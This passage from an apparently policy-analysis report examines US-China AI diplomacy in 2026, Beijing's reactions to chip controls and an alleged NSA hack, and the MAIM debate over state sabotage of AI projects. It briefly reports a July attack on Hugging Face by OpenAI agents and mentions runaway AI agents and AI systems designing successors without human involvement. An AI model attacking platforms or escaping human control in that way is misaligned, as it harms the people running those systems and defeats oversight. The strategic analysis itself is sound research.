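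On 16 November the subject was an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao told reporters that AI was "the common wealth of all humanity" and that nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed circles, according to China News Service. The strikes did not come up in any of these exchanges, though the ministry or the military could have replied to the CNAS report on another day. Four days after the event, with the foreign press in the room, the ministry's answer on AI was calm and brief.

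More senior figures asked for cooperation. On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi met American delegates to a dialogue between the two countries' political parties in Beijing. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), from Vietnam's state radio, reports that he called for more joint work on technology and AI and opposed treating every issue as a matter of security. His reported remarks are fairly close to the Global Times commentary but do not mention terrorism.

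Moderate opinion was easy to find before September. In late May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Fudan's scholars may no longer have thought so after Stokes's event, but Wang's remarks suggest that they could still say so without contradicting the government.

### The AI dialogue from September to December

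The diplomacy began before the talk of strikes. In May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced the agreement between Xi and Trump. Stokes himself cited their meeting as a reason for improved prospects. Yam News, citing Reuters, reports that by early September the two sides were preparing formal talks for mid-September.

Those talks went ahead roughly on schedule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on Sunday 20 September, and then told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong site Now Finance. Bessent wanted the two countries to set procedures for runaway AI agents and for attacks by non-state groups. As an example, he cited the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which he blamed on OpenAI's management.

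The White House announced the results of Xi's state visit on 25 September and said the next exchange would come by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the site ChinaTechNews, compares the American text with the one China's State Council issued a day later. The American text establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has the same provisions but uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that the dialogue concerns the kind of system MAIM is meant to prevent.

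The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs, summarising the Chinese account, found very limited consensus and no material outcome. A director-general from the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, while a vice premier and the treasury secretary led the 2026 talks. Their seniority gave the 2026 talks more weight but also linked them to trade.

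Neither side had defined much by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the hotline. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI agents might break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Xiao Qian had raised much the same worry in the Tsinghua report. The reported agenda does not mention deliberate sabotage by one government against the other, and a hotline would help least in that case.

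In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that settled none of the disputes over chips. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para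 manter a IA*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts the two positions in its headline.

The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control, so the specific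 military commitment rests on an American account.

It also would not prevent the attacks Stokes discussed, because human officers would plan and order them. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The talk of strikes did no visible harm to this diplomacy. The dialogue took place less than three weeks after the event, the leaders met twice more before December, and Beijing kept asking for cooperation. One reason may be that Stokes held no office and no American official had endorsed him, as Guancha.cn partly acknowledged. Beijing's calm response to a think tank's report is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if the president or the Pentagon made the same threat. The talk of strikes does not seem to have helped the diplomacy either, since the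 two governments had already agreed in May to hold the dialogue.

In late November 聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th. It is not clear whether the round took place as planned or what it settled about the hotline. Officials were preparing it through the same channels as the trade talks, so the dialogue could easily lapse if the trade truce does. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the truce were the main unresolved issues.

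## How far chip controls predict reactions to sabotage

Chip controls gave Chinese suppliers captive customers, but a threat to sabotage AI projects would not. How well the chip case predicts Chinese reactions to such a threat depends on how much this and several smaller differences matter.

### Comparing the two kinds of pressure

The last column shows whether self-reliance advocates would gain more or less from sabotage, or the threat of it, than they gained from the controls.

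| | Chip controls | Sabotage of AI projects | Gain for self-reliance advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and attribution | A US agency publishes the rules and names the companies | Covert acts can pass for faults, but a threat only works if the target knows of it | Less from covert acts, perhaps as much from a public threat |
| Legality | American law, stretched to cover some foreign goods | States largely tolerate spying but not the bombing of a data centre in peacetime | Little from spying, more from a strike |
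| Physical harm | None directly | Anything from a spoiled training run to deaths | Unclear, since anger may turn to arms instead |
| Reversibility | Washington can withdraw a rule in public | Nobody can check a promise not to sabotage | More lasting |
| Who profits in China | Makers of substitute chips and tools | Security services, the armed forces, builders of protected sites | Less |
| Remedy | Chinese substitutes | Hardening, concealment, retaliation or a negotiated limit | Less, unless attackers get in through foreign products |

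The remedy probably matters most, because it decides where the money goes. Buying Chinese, the protection against an export ban, helps against sabotage only where the saboteur would have got in through a foreign product. The earlier formula for a ban adapts easily, with *c* still the extra yearly cost of the Chinese product. Let *q* be the chance of sabotage in any year, *D* the damage it would do, and *s* the share of that risk that a switch to Chinese products would remove. Switching makes sense once

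*s* × *q* × *D* > *c*.

With the same hypothetical figures, 10 million and 200 million yuan, the threshold is again 5% if all the risk comes through foreign products. If only a fifth of it does, the chance of sabotage has to be above 25% to justify the switch. For a missile attack *s* is zero, so no level of danger justifies the switch.

Self-reliance advocates would still have one good argument, that domestic chip factories would be a reserve for emergencies. A data centre that lost its Nvidia chips in an attack could not easily replace them while Washington restricts exports, whereas Huawei could in principle make more of its own. But this argument depends on the export controls staying in force, and saboteurs could tamper with the chip factories too.

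Security services have the most obvious claim on money for hardening against sabotage. They would want to screen staff, isolate networks and limit contact with foreign researchers. These measures would hurt advocates of integration, who want joint research and recruitment abroad, but would not bring Naura or Huawei any customers. To outsiders, this could look like a victory for techno-nationalists, because advocates of integration would be saying less.

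Sabotage also discourages the kind of public celebration that followed Huawei's Mate 60, because an AI developer that fears sabotage gains from looking less capable than it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold similarly expects both countries to respond to MAIM with extreme secrecy and counterespionage, and thinks China might spread false information to understate its progress. So surveys and social media would be poor guides to the reaction.

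The differences in legality and physical harm suggest that sabotage would provoke a stronger reaction than chip controls, though not necessarily one about technology. The Global Times compared strikes on data centres to terrorism, which would not have been plausible for a licensing rule. But Hu Xijin, who gave the angriest reply to the September 2026 talk of strikes, asked for nuclear warheads.

Fear of sabotage might outlast the threat by even more than distrust of American chips outlasted the H20 ban. When Washington withdrew the ban, Chinese companies could read the notice and place an order, but Beijing still discouraged them from buying. A government that promised not to sabotage AI projects would still have its hackers and missiles, and no one could check whether it would keep the promise.

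### The alleged attack on China's time centre

China has already accused the United States of preparing to sabotage part of its infrastructure. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre keeps Beijing Time, which telecommunications networks, banks, power grids and the armed forces use to synchronise their systems.

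*Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), published in China Daily, reports the ministry's chronology. According to the ministry, the NSA began stealing data from the phones of several staff in March 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. From April 2023, it allegedly used stolen login details to explore the centre's computers. The ministry said that between August 2023 and June 2024 the NSA used 42 hacking tools against the internal networks and tried to break into a high-precision ground-based timing system. It warned that an attack on Beijing Time could cause power cuts, stop transport and make space launches fail.

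The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the timing system as a backup for China's satellite navigation. Its article *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* quotes the ministry as saying that the Americans wanted to "disable and sabotage the system". Nobody claimed that the time signal had failed, so the accusation is of completed spying and intended sabotage.

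Outsiders cannot confirm either part. Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025) notes that the ministry's post claimed evidence but provided none. China's national computer emergency team did publish technical details, and its account on the Chinese news site Huanqiu describes malware disguised as parts of Microsoft Windows. When The Record reported the case, no Chinese ally or private security company had backed the claim, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it.

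Beijing's visible response was mostly defensive. The ministry said it had helped the centre cut off the attack and upgrade its protection, and the Global Times praised the security services for responding "effectively at every stage". This fits the expectation that security services benefit from sabotage, since the ministry both announced the attack and took credit for ending it.

China made almost no diplomatic response. The Foreign Ministry's transcript for the day after the accusation, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2025* (2025), does not mention the time centre. When Bloomberg asked about trade, Guo called for consultation on an equal footing. About a week after the accusation, negotiators in Kuala Lumpur reached a consensus that averted a 100% American tariff and postponed China's new licensing rules for rare earths, according to Caixin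 Global's *Trade War Monitor, Oct. 27* (2025). On 30 October, China's commerce ministry confirmed that it would suspend the rare earth controls it had enacted on 9 October for a year, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

Export curbs drew a much harsher response that year. Fortune (2025) reports that American curbs announced outside the agreed trade channel had derailed talks several times in recent months, and that Beijing responded by restricting the supply of rare earths that American factories need. Beijing therefore seems to have given up more to answer rules about chips and companies than to answer an alleged plot against its national clock. The curbs harmed companies immediately, whereas the alleged plot had failed.

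The case is weak evidence about AI projects, however. Beijing chose when to reveal the alleged attacks, which had ended 16 months earlier. It did so two months after agencies from more than a dozen allied countries blamed three Chinese technology companies for cyber-espionage, and The Record reports that Western commentators see such accusations from Beijing as attempts to deflect criticism. Beijing may also have retaliated in secret, and hackers who spoil a rival's training run in reply to an attack would have no reason to announce it.

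The accusation was also one of many. In 2022 China accused the NSA of hacking a university with military ties, and in 2023 it accused the United States of hacking earthquake monitors. In August 2025 a Chinese industry association said that foreign state hackers had carried out more than 600 attacks on important Chinese institutions in 2024. A spokesman endorsed its report in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). By October, Chinese officials could hardly have been shocked the way they were by the ZTE ban.

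Washington also kept a spying dispute from disrupting trade. Reuters' *U.S. halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the US government, to avoid derailing the truce, had dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a vast hacking campaign.

The ministry's story does suit self-reliance advocates in one way, because the attackers got in through a foreign phone and hid behind the name of an American operating system. Switching to Chinese products might have removed much of the risk, which makes *s* high in the formula. If saboteurs reached AI projects the same way, the reaction could look a lot like the reaction to the chip controls. However, the ministry did not name the phone's maker, and neither Cui nor the Associated Press reports that it asked anyone to stop using foreign phones.

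### What each side in the MAIM dispute assumes

American strategists disagree about whether MAIM would be stable, and part of the disagreement concerns how a threatened country behaves. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the proposal in 2025 with two colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their main objections:

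- The threat is hard to believe. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.
- Nobody knows when to attack. Intelligence about a rival's progress is poor, and there is no obvious threshold.
- The threat rewards haste. A country that reaches superintelligence before the attack comes can then prevent it.

The three warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argued that stopping an AI project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If so, the target gains little by obeying.

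In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is visible and comes from a known country, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a rival can gradually pass any limit without one clear violation. An attacked company could also rebuild, or spread its training over many sites. In a later essay for IAPS, Delaney estimated the odds of MAIM working with the United States as the target and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if America built superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but even this critic gives the MAIM scenario a fair chance of happening.

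In their reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from superintelligence itself. Spy agencies already monitor rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, so governments will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. Poor intelligence could lead them to attack too early in any case. MAIM's escalation ladder and inspections would give them a more structured way to handle that pressure.

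Hendrycks and Khoja also judge the proposal by a lower standard than their critics do. They argue that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a rival's project, provided the threat steers developers away from the most dangerous method, in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. They also argue that red lines can stay vague, noting that nobody has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to a bid for total dominance and call sabotage self-defence.

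Neither camp says much about politics inside the target country. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a threatened state as a single actor that weighs costs and, under enough pressure, accepts an arrangement that benefits both sides. The only domestic audience they mention is the saboteur's own citizens, to whom they think an attack would be easy to justify. Mazarr recognises that leaders' perceptions may matter as much as the facts and that Washington and Beijing distrust each other, but he does not discuss factions either. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, comes closer to the issue. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the last is that the threatened party must respond sufficiently to costs and benefits. A government afraid of its own nationalists might not meet that condition.

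The IAPS critics consider domestic politics only in the United States. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American leaders who negotiated under a Chinese threat could seem to be "giving in to blackmail", which might prevent a settlement that would serve the country. Delaney adds that militarists and China hawks might win the argument in Washington. He models China as a unified actor, an assumption he calls "somewhat accurate".

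This one-sidedness weakens the critics' argument, because the blackmail problem is not unique to the United States. A Chinese leader who halted an AI project after a public American threat would face the same charge. China's government is also less unified than it is in Delaney's model. Its agencies disagreed about foreign technology before the ZTE ban, and Beijing changed course twice on the H200 in seven months.

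The chip controls are the nearest real test of how American pressure on AI affects Chinese politics, but none of these analysts uses them that way. Delaney's essay mentions them only in an endnote, among pressures "not directly related to AI". Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention them, and instead offer a comparison with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That is a better match for sabotage, because it involves attacks on a project that the attacker fears. But they use it to explain how MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation, and do not ask whether the pressure strengthened Iranian hardliners.

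The chip case supports the critics on one point. Pressure led China to protect itself more than to concede, as YMTC's early campaign to remove American products shows. But Chinese leaders wanted advanced chips anyway, while Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not yet see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching in AI. Beijing might concede more easily to a threat to stop a project it doesn't consider vital.

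China would also face both pressures at once, because the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues proposed combines sabotage threats with keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands. If Chinese self-reliance then grew, it would be hard to tell which pressure had caused it.

### Where the two views predict different things

If Washington adopted MAIM as policy, the two camps would expect different behaviour from Beijing, most clearly over hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting AI projects would take so much time and effort that a country would fall behind, so a sensible rival would leave its projects partly exposed. If a rival hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation of belligerent intentions. Mazarr wants the United States itself to disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller, two other RAND analysts, likewise propose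 a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). By their reasoning and Mazarr's, hardening in China would be ordinary prudence.

This disagreement is the most dangerous one, because both camps could see a data centre being covered in concrete and draw opposite conclusions. The chip case favours the RAND reading. American officials could have taken YMTC's campaign as preparation for a confrontation, but the company was trying to survive a ban it expected.

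Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead towards openness, because wary governments would want inspections and a credible threat could enforce them. Arnold expects it to reduce openness. Chinese AI companies publish many of their models, so a change in what they publish could be an early sign of which view is correct. If MAIM became American policy, and Moonshot AI or Z.ai then stopped publishing their best models while foreign researchers found it harder to visit, Arnold would look right. An offer from Beijing to let inspectors into a large data centre would be strong evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

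Another test is whether a threatened developer slows its research or speeds it up. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that it would avoid handing AI research over to AI systems, because doing so would be the most likely trigger for an attack. The RAND critics predict that it would hurry to finish before the attack came. Outsiders would struggle to see which was happening inside a Chinese company, and Arnold doubts that spies would do much better.

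The two views also differ about what would follow a first act of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the target of a small attack would understand that it had crossed a line, even if it didn't know who was responsible. Their critics expect the target to misread the attack or the conflict to escalate. The time-centre case gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support, since Beijing responded to what it claimed were preparations for sabotage by strengthening its defences and continuing to negotiate. But the attackers stole data without breaking anything, and an AI developer that lost months of training might react differently.

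Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to come to seem acceptable as self-defence as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean. A sign of this in China would be scholars or officials defending China's right to sabotage an American project. None of the Chinese writers who addressed AI governance before September 2026 did so, and the commentators who replied to the talk of strikes condemned such attacks or threatened to answer them with force.
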